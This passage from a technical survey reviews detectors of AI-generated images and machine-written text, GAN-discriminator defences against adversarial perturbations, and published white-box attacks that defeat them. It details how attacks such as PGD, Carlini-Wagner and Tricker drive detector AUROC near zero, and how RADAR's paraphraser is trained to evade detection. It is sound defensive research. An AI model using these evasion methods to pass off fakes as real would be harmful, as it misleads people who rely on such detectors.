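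These results also don't follow the order the theory predicts. The unmodified discriminator was 82% accurate on DALL-E 3 but only 65% on StarGAN v2, a GAN. Differences in cropping, compression or subject between the real and fake sets may have affected accuracy as much as the generator did.

### Cross-generator detection in 2025 and 2026

Frozen CLIP features did not fully solve the problem of detecting images from new generators. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly to test perturbed fakes, also measured detectors on unaltered images from four text-to-image diffusion models. The real and generated images had matching formats and compression, so detectors could not use those to tell them apart. The published CLIP detector from 2023 had an AUROC of 0.68, and the ProGAN-trained detector it was meant to improve on had 0.46. After retraining on fakes from the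 same four models, the CLIP detector reached 0.95 and the other reached 0.99.

Retraining the CLIP detector changes only its linear layer, so the frozen features must have contained most of the necessary information, but a layer trained on ProGAN fakes did not use it well. Once both detectors had examples of fakes from the source being tested, the fully trained one was slightly better. Freezing a network helps with unfamiliar sources, but is less useful when the defender already has samples.

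The best recent detectors do much better on unseen generators. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, present FOX, which uses DINOv3, a network that learned from images alone by matching different views of the same picture. They compared frozen networks on five unseen generators, and DINOv3 had an average AUROC of 0.988, against 0.881 for CLIP. They then adapted DINOv3 lightly on a training set in which 98% of the fakes came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Here are results for some of the 14 unseen generators in their main test:

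| Detector | GigaGAN | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Mean over 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, as published | 0.934 | 0.723 | 0.294 | 0.638 |
| RINE, retrained on FOX's data | 0.801 | 0.980 | 0.748 | 0.879 |
| B-Free, as published | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.731 | 0.933 |
| B-Free, retrained on FOX's data | 0.801 | 0.991 | 0.789 | 0.914 |
| FOX | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.974 |

Adjusting RINE's threshold made it highly accurate on GenImage but would not fix its results on GPT-Image-2, where an AUROC of 0.294 means it usually scores fakes as more real than real photographs. Retraining RINE improved its results on GPT-Image-2 but worsened them on GigaGAN, so new training data can make a detector worse at detecting older fakes.

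FOX still performs poorly on some generators. Across a wider set of 33 generators, its mean AUROC was 0.961 and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 89.8%, but its AUROC on FLUX.2 Klein was only 0.536. On Adobe's Firefly, its AUROC was 0.900 but its accuracy was 58.7%, so most of that failure came from the threshold. A defender would not know in advance which of these problems a new generator would cause.

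Like OpenGAN's results, FOX's depended on how the researchers chose the checkpoint. On held-out images from the training source, every version of the adapted network had an AUROC of about 0.999. On unseen generators, the version chosen by that measure scored 0.950, worse than frozen DINOv3, while the version chosen on a separately collected set of fakes scored 0.997.

Other 2026 results vary with the age and type of the fakes. *GenShield* (2026) averages 94.9% accuracy on a benchmark of older GANs and diffusion models, from ProGAN to DALL-E 2. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tests detectors on AI-generated scientific figures and finds that they do much better on figures from the generator they were trained on. One detector caught 95% of the figures made by a GPT model but only 12% of those made by another model, Banana.

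*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) reports that existing detectors also perform worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. The dataset includes images of receipts, documents and web pages, and some of its images are real ones in which the model changed only a few details. In images of text and tables, the traces of generation may be in how the text is aligned or how the table lines are drawn, which a detector trained on photographs is unlikely to have learned to recognize.

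### Machine-written text and radio signals

In some adversarial games, the detector is the intended product. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector of machine-written text against a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites such text to make it look human. A third language model, which stays fixed, produces the original machine text by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 160,000 human-written web documents. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations, and its reward is the detector's estimate of how likely the result is to be human-written. It is trained with reinforcement learning because text is made of discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through them as easily as through pixels.

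The detector $D$ trains on human text, the original machine text and the paraphraser's versions $G(x)$, minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log D(x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{machine}}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{machine}}\left[\log(1-D(G(x)))\right]$$

The weight λ is 0.5 because there are two machine texts for every human one. By the same derivation as for an ordinary GAN, the ideal score is

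$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{machine}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{paraphrased}}(x)}$$

If the paraphraser became perfect, the detector could no longer identify paraphrased text, but it could still recognise unaltered machine text, much as OpenGAN could still recognise outliers like those in its training data.

The researchers compared RADAR with six other detectors on text from eight language models, using four sets of documents. These are the average AUROCs for RADAR and four of the others:

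| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.627 | 0.806 |
| Log rank (how predictable each word is) | 0.904 | 0.426 | 0.209 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.434 | 0.159 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 | 0.820 |

RADAR does best on rewrites from its own paraphraser, as the theory predicts, but it also works well on those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in training. This is good evidence that an adversarial game can produce a detector that works on text from generators it wasn't trained against. However, RADAR has some advantages over an ordinary discriminator: its detector and paraphraser both start as pretrained language models, the detector also trains on unaltered machine text, and the researchers kept the version with the best AUROC on validation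 text of both kinds.

How well a detector works on another language model's text still depends on which model it was trained on. A detector trained on text from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, kept 95% of the AUROC of a detector trained specifically for LLaMA text. A detector trained on LLaMA text kept 68% when tested on Vicuna text. On text from GPT-4, three of the eight RADAR detectors had an AUROC above 0.8, and the best reached 0.915. All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger ones.

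An AUROC of 0.857 is also too low for some uses. If scores for human and machine texts were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of human texts would catch only about 45% of machine texts. Hu and colleagues advise further checks before anyone uses a result as evidence, which seems right for uses such as accusing someone of cheating.

A similar game can train a detector of rogue radio transmitters, devices that pose as authorised ones. Each transmitter has small hardware imperfections that distort its signal distinctively. The generator learns to imitate the signals of authorised transmitters, and the discriminator learns to tell the imitations from real recordings. But an intruder's hardware adds its own distortions, which may be nothing like the generator's mistakes. High accuracy on generated signals would therefore be weak evidence that the discriminator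 can detect real intruders. A better test would use physical transmitters left out of training, recorded on different days and in different places, because surroundings also change the signal.

### When a retained discriminator is enough

A retained discriminator can be enough when the defender knows the fakes will come from the generator it was trained with. For example, a company might want to keep its own GAN's images out of a dataset. Even then, the discriminator must accept new real images, which BigGAN's often did not. The company could instead freeze the generator and train a new detector on its output. This takes more work, but it avoids training against a changing generator and choosing among unstable checkpoints, so the main advantage of keeping the old discriminator is convenience.

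The case for using a discriminator is stronger for data such as messages on a car's internal network, where there may be few examples of attacks and no large pretrained model to supply features. A discriminator is also usually much smaller than a model like DINOv3, which matters on cheap hardware. It could serve as a first filter in such settings, provided the defender tests it on fakes that did not come from the generator it was trained with.

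For images from the open internet or an identity check, a separately trained detector is clearly better. The evidence favours building it on a large pretrained network, frozen or lightly adapted, and training it on fakes from several kinds of model. The defender should choose the checkpoint using fakes from sources outside the training set and set the threshold on real images like those the system will receive. Images from new generators will still get past the detector sometimes, so the defender needs to keep collecting them and retraining, while checking that it still catches older fakes.

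## Detecting perturbed inputs

GAN training teaches a discriminator to reject the flaws of generated images, and a perturbed photograph has none of them. Wang and colleagues therefore train a discriminator that also recognises classes, and they reject an image when its apparent class does not match the classifier's label.

### Why small perturbations go unnoticed

FGSM moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that hurts the classifier. To a first approximation, this changes the discriminator's logit by

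$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\, d_i$$

where $g_i$ is the classifier's gradient at pixel value $i$ and $d_i$ is the discriminator's. If the two gradients are unrelated, about half of the terms raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. An attack on the discriminator itself would give every term the same sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and normally distributed gradients, that attack would move the score about $\sqrt{2n/\pi} \approx 44$ times as far. A perturbation that completely changes the classifier's answer may therefore barely move the discriminator's score. This is only a rough guide, because two networks that learn from the same images probably have somewhat related gradients.

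Santhanam and Grnarova found lower discriminator scores for perturbed images, especially for attacks that did more damage to the classifier. But they plot the scores without giving an AUROC or a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how many attacks a threshold would catch. Some real CIFAR-10 images also scored low, often ones with patches or unnatural artefacts. Santhanam and Grnarova suggest setting the threshold at the average score of images perturbed by one known attack. If those scores are roughly symmetric, about half of the attacked images would score above the threshold and go undetected.

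### A discriminator that also names the class

Wang and colleagues use an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator receives a class label $c$ along with the random vector $z$ and returns an image $G(z|c)$. Its discriminator has two outputs: $D(x)$, the usual estimate that the image is real, and $p_D(c|x)$, the probability that it belongs to class $c$. Training uses two quantities:

$$L_{\text{source}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z|c))\right)\right]$$

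$$L_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log p_D(c|x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\left[\log p_D(c|G(z|c))\right]$$

The discriminator maximises $L_{\text{source}} + L_{\text{class}}$ and the generator minimises $L_{\text{source}} - L_{\text{class}}$. Their objectives conflict on whether the discriminator can tell real images from generated ones, but both improve when it predicts the class correctly.

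At test time, the base classifier first gives the image a label $\hat{c}$. The detector then computes

$$S_d(x) = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c}|x)$$

and rejects the image if $S_d$ is below the threshold. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the two probabilities, which treats them as independent. The defender can set the threshold from the highest tolerable false alarm rate, so neither training nor calibration requires any attacks.

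Wang and colleagues also test a reconstruction score, which uses the generator instead:

$$S_g(x) = \min_z \left\|x - G(z|\hat{c})\right\|^2$$

$S_g$ is the smallest difference between the input and any image the generator can make of the predicted class. A large value suggests an attack. A third detector fits a multivariate Gaussian to $D(x)$, $p_D(\hat{c}|x)$ and $S_g$ together and rejects inputs that fit it poorly.

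Suppose an attacker perturbs a handwritten 6 until the classifier labels it a 7. The image still looks like a 6, and the discriminator probably still classifies it as one, because the attacker did not target the discriminator. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the score would respond:

| Quantity | Clean 6, labelled 6 | Perturbed 6, labelled 7 |
|---|---|---|
| $D(x)$ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
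| $p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$ | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| $S_d$ | −0.24 | −4.96 |

An ordinary discriminator provides only the first row, where the two images are hard to tell apart. Nearly all of the fall in $S_d$ comes from the class term. The reconstruction error should rise too, since the generator has to produce a 7 and no ordinary 7 closely matches a 6.

The class term requires a discriminator that covers all the classes, unlike Smutny's single-digit discriminators. The term can also fail if one perturbation fools both networks, since adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data. It does not help detect generated images that the classifier labels correctly.

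### Grey-box results

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 classifiers with clean accuracies of 99.4% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, using one of two methods:

- FGSM, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack in the $L_2$ norm, with κ = 14. A low-confidence version stopped once the target class was just ahead of the others, and a high-confidence version required a probability above 90%.

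Their measure is partial AUROC for false alarm rates up to 20%. A perfect detector would score 0.2 and guessing would score 0.02. The discriminator's 0.188 against high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10 is therefore strong, while the reconstruction score's 0.018 is no better than chance. Dividing by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, where guessing gets 10%:

| Detector | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Tiny ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner |
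|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, $S_d$ | 96% | 94% | 91% | 77% |
| Reconstruction, $S_g$ | 76% | 9% | 10% | not tested |
| All three statistics | 96% | 90% | 81% | not tested |
| f-AnoGAN | 49% | 29% | 28% | 29% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 52% | 89% | 46% |
| ADA | 86% | 80% | 89% | 66% |

The Carlini-Wagner columns show results for high-confidence attacks. The last two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and ADA, don't use a GAN. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the classifier's hidden features are from the average for the predicted class, and ADA models the features of several hidden layers with mixtures of Gaussians. The discriminator was clearly better than both against Carlini-Wagner attacks on colour images, but only about 2 points better against FGSM on CIFAR-10.

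An average over false alarm rates up to 20% is a lenient measure, since most systems would need a much lower rate. The detection rate can't fall as the false alarm rate rises, so a partial AUROC of 0.188 implies that the detector catches at least 76% of those CIFAR-10 attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. At 1%, it implies no minimum. For Tiny ImageNet, the minimum at 5% is only 6%, although the true figure is probably much higher. In a separate test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the grey-box system defeat rate stayed close to zero, but at a threshold that rejected 14% of clean images.

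The clean test images were only those that the classifier labelled correctly, which leaves out about 39% of Tiny ImageNet. The class term would probably reject many of the omitted images. That would be useful because the classifier mislabels them, but the detector would then reject more clean images in practice than the published curves show.

Wang and colleagues report results only for $S_d$ as a whole, so we can't tell how much $D(x)$ contributes to detection. If the class term accounts for most of the performance, an ordinary second classifier might detect these attacks nearly as well without a GAN.

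The drop on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, may come partly from the GAN. Wang and colleagues note that AC-GANs are prone to mode collapse and become harder to train as the number of classes grows.

The researchers also tried training the GAN on the classifier's hidden features instead of on images. With features from the first convolutional layer, the average detection rate for high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 90%. Later layers looked less promising. When the researchers plotted cat images that an attack had made the classifier label as dogs, the attacked images were grouped with the clean cats in the first layer, lay between cats and dogs in the eleventh, and in some cases were very close to clean dogs in the last hidden layer.

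Kong and Ramanan found that late classifier features helped their discriminator recognise unfamiliar classes. These features are a poor choice for detecting perturbed inputs, because an attack succeeds by making them resemble those of the wrong class.

### Reconstruction scores

The reconstruction score failed on CIFAR-10 because the generator could not reproduce even clean photographs. The error was large for every image, and an attack changed it little. MNIST digits vary much less within each class, so the generator could reproduce clean ones accurately. Combining the reconstruction error with the discriminator's outputs barely changed detection on MNIST and worsened it on CIFAR-10.

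Reconstruction is also slow. Finding the best $z$ for an MNIST image took around 300 gradient descent steps, whereas the discriminator needs one forward pass. On the same graphics card, computing the reconstruction score took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and running the discriminator took 0.002 seconds.

f-AnoGAN, a detector designed for medical scans, avoids this search by training an encoder to choose $z$ directly. It scores an image by its reconstruction error and by how much the discriminator's hidden features differ between the image and its reconstruction. It takes no account of the predicted class, and its average detection rates in Wang and colleagues' tests were 44–50% on MNIST and 26–33% on the colour datasets. These are better than guessing but too low for a defence.

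On CIFAR-10, f-AnoGAN still did better than the class-conditional reconstruction score. Knowing the predicted class therefore did not make up for the generator's poor image reconstructions.

Reconstruction can work when every clean input belongs to one narrow class. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Regularized Generative Dual Adversarial Network For Abnormal Detection*, trained a detector on clean images of stop signs. It passes each image through two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Here are its AUROCs for four attacks:

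| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Uses only the classifier's decisions | 0.905 |
| FGSM | Takes one gradient step | 0.844 |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | Repeats FGSM in smaller steps | 0.859 |
| DeepFool | Looks for the nearest decision boundary | 0.846 |

In an ablation on stop signs, adding the second autoencoder to a version with one autoencoder and a discriminator raised the AUROC from 0.40 to 0.89. Without it, attacked signs tended to have smaller errors than clean ones, hence the AUROC below 0.5. Training requires no attacks, but a defender would have trouble anticipating this reversal without attacks to test on.

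### Relabelling rejected images

A defender may want to label a flagged image rather than reject it. Wang and colleagues use the discriminator's most probable class other than the base classifier's label. For high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attacks that the detector caught, this gave the correct label for 90% of MNIST images and 84% of CIFAR-10 images. Defense-GAN, an earlier method that classifies the generator's closest reconstruction instead of the input, was correct for 93% and 33%.

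These figures leave out clean images that the detector rejects by mistake. If the classifier had labelled such an image correctly, relabelling excludes the correct label and guarantees a wrong answer. Suppose that one image in a hundred is attacked, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Among 10,000 images, the detector would catch 90 attacks, and relabelling would correct about 76 of them. The detector would also reject 495 clean images, and relabelling would replace every correct label among them with a wrong one.

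Keeping the original label among the options would be much safer. It lowers accuracy on detected CIFAR-10 attacks only slightly, from 84.2% to 82.7%, and some wrongly rejected images would keep their correct labels.

Santhanam and Grnarova instead try to repair the image. They search for a generator output that is close to the input and gets a high discriminator score, then classify that output. This raised the classifier's accuracy on images perturbed by PGD from 2% to 81% on MNIST and from 6% to 53% on CIFAR-10. But accuracy on MNIST images perturbed by BIM rose only from 2% to 15%. BIM and PGD are very similar attacks, so the large gap suggests that the repair is fragile.

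### AEGIS

*AEGIS* trains its discriminator on labelled attacks to sort images into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional and geometric. A patch is a strong pattern confined to a small part of the image. Functional attacks change properties such as texture or material, and geometric attacks rotate, scale or warp the image. Training used 100,000 clean and 100,000 attacked images from Tiny ImageNet. The discriminator is part of a GAN, but it is much closer to an ordinary supervised detector than to a retained discriminator.

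The system next makes ten randomly altered copies of the image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and computes five measures of how much the base classifier's predictions and features vary between copies. A final network then uses these measures to choose one of the six categories and estimate its own uncertainty.

The complete system has an accuracy of 90.7% and an AUROC of 0.921. Its AUROC was highest for FGSM, at 0.961, and PGD, at 0.942, and lowest for geometric attacks, at 0.883. The ablations removed or replaced one part at a time:

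| Version | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.921 | 90.7% |
| Without the discriminator | 0.875 | 86.2% |
| Without the altered copies | 0.881 | 87.1% |
| Without the five measures | 0.887 | 87.4% |
| Ordinary softmax output in the final network | 0.858 | 85.2% |
| No defence | 0.802 | 82.3% |

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because the test set had 50,000 attacked images and 10,000 clean ones. The paper defines accuracy as the share of images placed in the correct one of six categories. If the figures instead measure how often the system correctly labels images as clean or attacked, a system that labeled every image as attacked would score 83%.

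It is also unclear how the discriminator produces its apparent gain of 4.5 points. The published algorithm passes only the five measures to the final network, not the discriminator's output. Elsewhere, the paper describes the discriminator as a filter that rejects suspicious images early, which could explain the gain.

The discriminator's figures do not fit the test set either. It caught 89.6% of attacked images and rejected 3.8% of clean ones, with a precision of 93.4%. These figures are consistent only if about 38% of the images were attacked, but 83% of the test set was attacked.

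*AEGIS* calls its attacker white-box because the attacker has full access to the base classifier. However, none of the reported attacks optimises a perturbation against the discriminator or the later stages, so these results are grey-box by the definitions used here.

The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is thin. A "zero-day" test combined PGD with rotation and scaling, and AUROC fell to 0.865. The combination was new to the system, but its training had included both PGD and geometric attacks. A better test used the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks that includes improved versions of PGD). The paper covers this test in one sentence, reporting AUROCs of around 0.84 to 0.86 without details for each attack. If those figures hold up, the system performs somewhat worse on new attacks but does not fail completely.

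### Clean data or known attacks

A detector trained only on clean data can't specialise too narrowly in known attacks, but it may not respond to attacks at all.

Early results from training detectors on adversarial attacks were mixed. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) found that detectors trained on one attack also worked on similar and weaker ones, which helps only if later attacks are no stronger than the one used in training.

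More recent detectors generalise better. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) describes each image with 51 simple statistics, such as the strength of its high frequencies and edges, and gives these to a small classifier. One version, trained on Carlini-Wagner attacks, was 99.7% accurate on new examples of that attack. On DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images, accuracy fell to 89.8% but AUROC was still 0.993. The scores still separated clean images from attacked ones almost perfectly, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the decision threshold.

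*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports strong AUROCs for a detector trained only on PGD and tested on Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two other attacks. Such results weaken the general claim that detectors trained on known attacks fail on new ones, although a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poorly chosen threshold.

A direct comparison comes from Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, who detect adversarial patches from clusters of strong activity in a classifier's first layer. They trained the same network in two ways, once with attacked images and once with clean images and random noise in place of attacks. These are the accuracies on images with a single patch:

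| Dataset | Activity thresholds used | Trained with attacks | Trained without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 10 | 91.4% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| INRIA | 50 | 96.5% | 98.6% |

Training with attacks usually helped, but its effect ranged from a gain of more than 10 points to a loss. Patches are also much more conspicuous than small perturbations spread over an image, so training only on clean images might be less effective for detecting the small perturbations.

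Detectors trained only on clean data can also fail badly on new attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on whole families of attack that were missing from training. These attacks are new kinds of intrusion rather than small perturbations, but detecting the unfamiliar is a similar problem in both cases. Two detectors trained only on normal traffic had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, but at a 1% false alarm rate they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of the unfamiliar attacks.

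Detectors trained on the other attack families were unreliable as well. One neural network caught 88% of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four. A single good result on a new attack may therefore be luck. Neither *AEGIS* nor Wang and colleagues report how much their detectors' results vary between training runs.

Other detectors can also avoid training on attacks without using a GAN. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to build a detector that needs neither labelled attacks nor a particular base classifier. A defender considering a class-conditional GAN should compare it with such detectors, which avoid the difficulties of GAN training.

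The class-conditional discriminator has an advantage over other clean-only detectors because the mismatch it looks for, between the classifier's label and its own class, should also reveal new kinds of attack. Every successful attack gives the image a wrong label, whatever method produced the perturbation. However, Wang and colleagues' main comparison covers only two attack methods, and the mismatch appears only if the perturbation leaves the discriminator's class unchanged. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make both networks choose the same wrong class, and Wang and colleagues found that this always worked when they put no limit on the size of the perturbation.

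## White-box attacks on the detector

Almost all the detection rates given so far for perturbed inputs come from attacks that did not target the detector. An attacker who has the discriminator and its threshold can instead look for inputs that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Most detectors tested this way have caught very little.

### Using the discriminator's gradient

A gradient attack needs to know how a small change to each pixel would change the score. A retained discriminator can supply this, because GAN training depends on it. The generator has no direct access to real data and learns only through the discriminator, by the chain rule:

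$$\frac{\partial D(G(z))}{\partial \theta_G} = \left.\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=G(z)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_G}$$

Here $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's parameters. The first factor gives the changes to the image that would raise its score, and the second relates those changes to the parameters. An attacker with a copy of the discriminator can compute the first factor for any image and change the pixels directly. The attacker also has an advantage over the generator, because the deployed discriminator stays fixed during the attacker's search instead of updating as the generator improves, as it did in training.

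For a wholly generated image, a higher score is all the attacker needs, since the classifier's label is usually the intended one already. A perturbed photograph has to meet three conditions:

$$\|x'-x\| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad s(x') \geq \tau$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $s$ is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. The last two are yes-or-no conditions with no gradient, so attacks replace them with a joint loss:

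$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \; L_f(x+\delta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \tau - s(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term, $L_f$, falls to zero once the classifier makes a mistake, and the second does so once the score reaches the threshold. The parameter λ sets the balance between them.

A rough linear model can estimate how much larger a perturbation must be to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Suppose that fooling the classifier takes a perturbation of $L_2$ length $a$, that the detector then rejects the image, and that correcting the detector's score takes a further change of length $b$. If the two changes are unrelated, they are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the total length is about $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The attacker then needs a perturbation only 12% longer than before when $b$ is half of $a$, and only 41% longer when $b$ equals $a$. The increase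 would be larger if fooling the classifier tended to lower the detector's score, and smaller if one change served both purposes.

### The class-conditional detector

Wang and colleagues ran a white-box test of their detector, which combines the discriminator's realism score with the probability the discriminator gives to the classifier's label, and rejects an image when the combined score is low. They added the discriminator's score to the attack's objective and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the detector's threshold set to reject 14% of clean images. The system defeat rate, which had stayed near zero in the grey-box test, rose with the perturbation budget, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the perturbation.

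The result without a budget is only weak evidence against the detector. An attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a cat with a real photograph of a dog, which both networks will probably classify as a dog. Any detector that accepts real photographs will fail in that setting. The rise in the defeat rate under limited budgets is more serious, especially since a 14% false alarm rate already favors the defender. A system that could reject only 1% of clean images would need a lower threshold, which is easier for an attacker to reach.

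The class term may also be easier to defeat than it appears, since perturbations often transfer between networks trained on the same data. Grey-box attacks rarely shifted the discriminator's output far enough, but a joint attack can continue until it does.

As printed, the attack's objective appears to reward a lower discriminator score, although the detector rejects images with low scores. If the experiment used the same sign, the attack partly optimized for images that were easier to detect, and the reported defeat rates understate what an attack with the correct sign would achieve. A misprint seems more likely, because an attack that pushed images towards rejection would probably not succeed every time, although a large enough change towards the target class might raise the score anyway. Either way, the test gives no reason to think that the detector withstands a white-box attack.

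### Ten detectors in 2017

The 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner is still the standard demonstration that detectors fail against informed attackers. It covered ten detection schemes from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis to look for unusual statistics, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred or randomised the input. None used a retained discriminator, although the second networks are similar to one.

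One of those networks was the MNIST detector mentioned earlier, which caught 98% of grey-box attacks. To attack it together with the classifier, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function with one extra class for "adversarial":

$$H(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ \left(Z_D(x)+1\right) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the extra class} \end{cases}$$

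$Z_F$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the input. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 12, so $H$ chooses it. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of only 4, so $H$ chooses the same class as the classifier. An ordinary attack that makes $H$ choose a particular wrong digit therefore fools the classifier and avoids detection at the same time.

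This attack succeeded on every image. The average $L_2$ perturbation was 2.31, a 13% increase from 2.05 for the undefended classifier. In the linear model above, that corresponds to a correction of about 1.06 to fool the detector, roughly half of the 2.05 needed to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. The detector performed poorly there even against attackers who didn't know about it, rejecting 40% of clean images when it caught 70% of attacks.

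The other schemes did little better. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Under white-box attack, five added no robustness, three slightly increased the perturbation required, and two helped more but only on simple datasets. No scheme forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detectors without access to them, by training substitutes and attacking those.

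These results depended heavily on the choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was. They built $H$ to be mostly linear because their attack uses a single constant to weigh the loss against the size of the perturbation, and no constant works throughout the search if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

### Detectors of synthetic images

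Modern detectors of AI-generated images classify unaltered images much better than those of 2017 did, but they are no harder to attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven of them while building RAID. In the white-box test, they ran ten steps of PGD against each detector with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, using 1,000 real photographs and 4,000 images from four diffusion models. AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two.

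They also attacked each detector without access to it, by optimising the perturbation against the other six. The table shows four of the seven:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | White-box attack | Attack on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP features, retrained | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Network originally trained on ProGAN fakes, retrained | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| RINE | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
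| Detector of 9-by-9 pixel patches, retrained | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

These attacks perturbed both the real photographs and the fakes, pushing each towards the wrong class, so an AUROC of 0 means the detector scored every perturbed fake as more real than every perturbed photograph. Most people who pass off fakes as real have no reason to tamper with other people's photographs. A defender who faced only perturbed fakes would see less extreme figures.

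The perturbation budget was also large. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.63 at 16/255 in the released dataset and 0.85 at 8/255. Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that the changes are invisible. But general damage to the images explains little of the failure. Random noise within the same limits lowered AUROC by only 10–16%, while attacks built on the other six detectors lowered it by an average of 65% at 8/255 and by more at larger budgets.

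Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, perturbed only the fakes. They tested four detectors on images from five generators and measured the detection rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Before any attack, the detectors caught 90.4% of the fakes on average. White-box PGD at 16/255 reduced this to 2.9%. Three of the detectors caught nothing, so the fourth, RINE, must have caught between 11% and 12%.

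Two newer attacks cut the average detection rate even further, to 1.6% and 0.4%. To fool one detector, GramNet, they typically changed a colour value by less than 2 steps out of 255, well below the limit of 16.

Awad and colleagues report no false alarm rates, so a stricter threshold might catch some of these fakes. A white-box attacker would know the new threshold, though, and could keep perturbing the image until it passed.

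Another attack in their study, Tricker, is particularly relevant to a retained discriminator because its training is much like training a GAN's generator against a discriminator that never updates. Tricker is a network that takes a fake image and returns a slightly altered version. It is trained to maximise a frozen detector's "real" score for the altered image while keeping that image close to the original. Tricker cut the average detection rate to 0.7%. Training took less than two and a half hours on average, after which altering an image took about 13 milliseconds. A white-box attacker with many images to disguise therefore needs little time per image.

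Neither study used a discriminator kept from a GAN as its detector. The detectors they used are better at catching unfamiliar fakes than the retained discriminators tested so far, but they fail because they are differentiable networks that an attacker can optimise against. A retained discriminator has the same weakness, and nothing in ordinary GAN training would make it more resistant.

### When the attacker lacks the detector

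Keeping the detector secret helps to some extent. When Awad and colleagues made perturbations against one detector and tested them on the other three, the average detection rate was about 46% for the most transferable attack and 68% for Tricker. Transfer was also asymmetric: GramNet caught 6% of fakes from generators not used in the training when Tricker was trained against RINE, while RINE caught 96% when Tricker was trained against GramNet.

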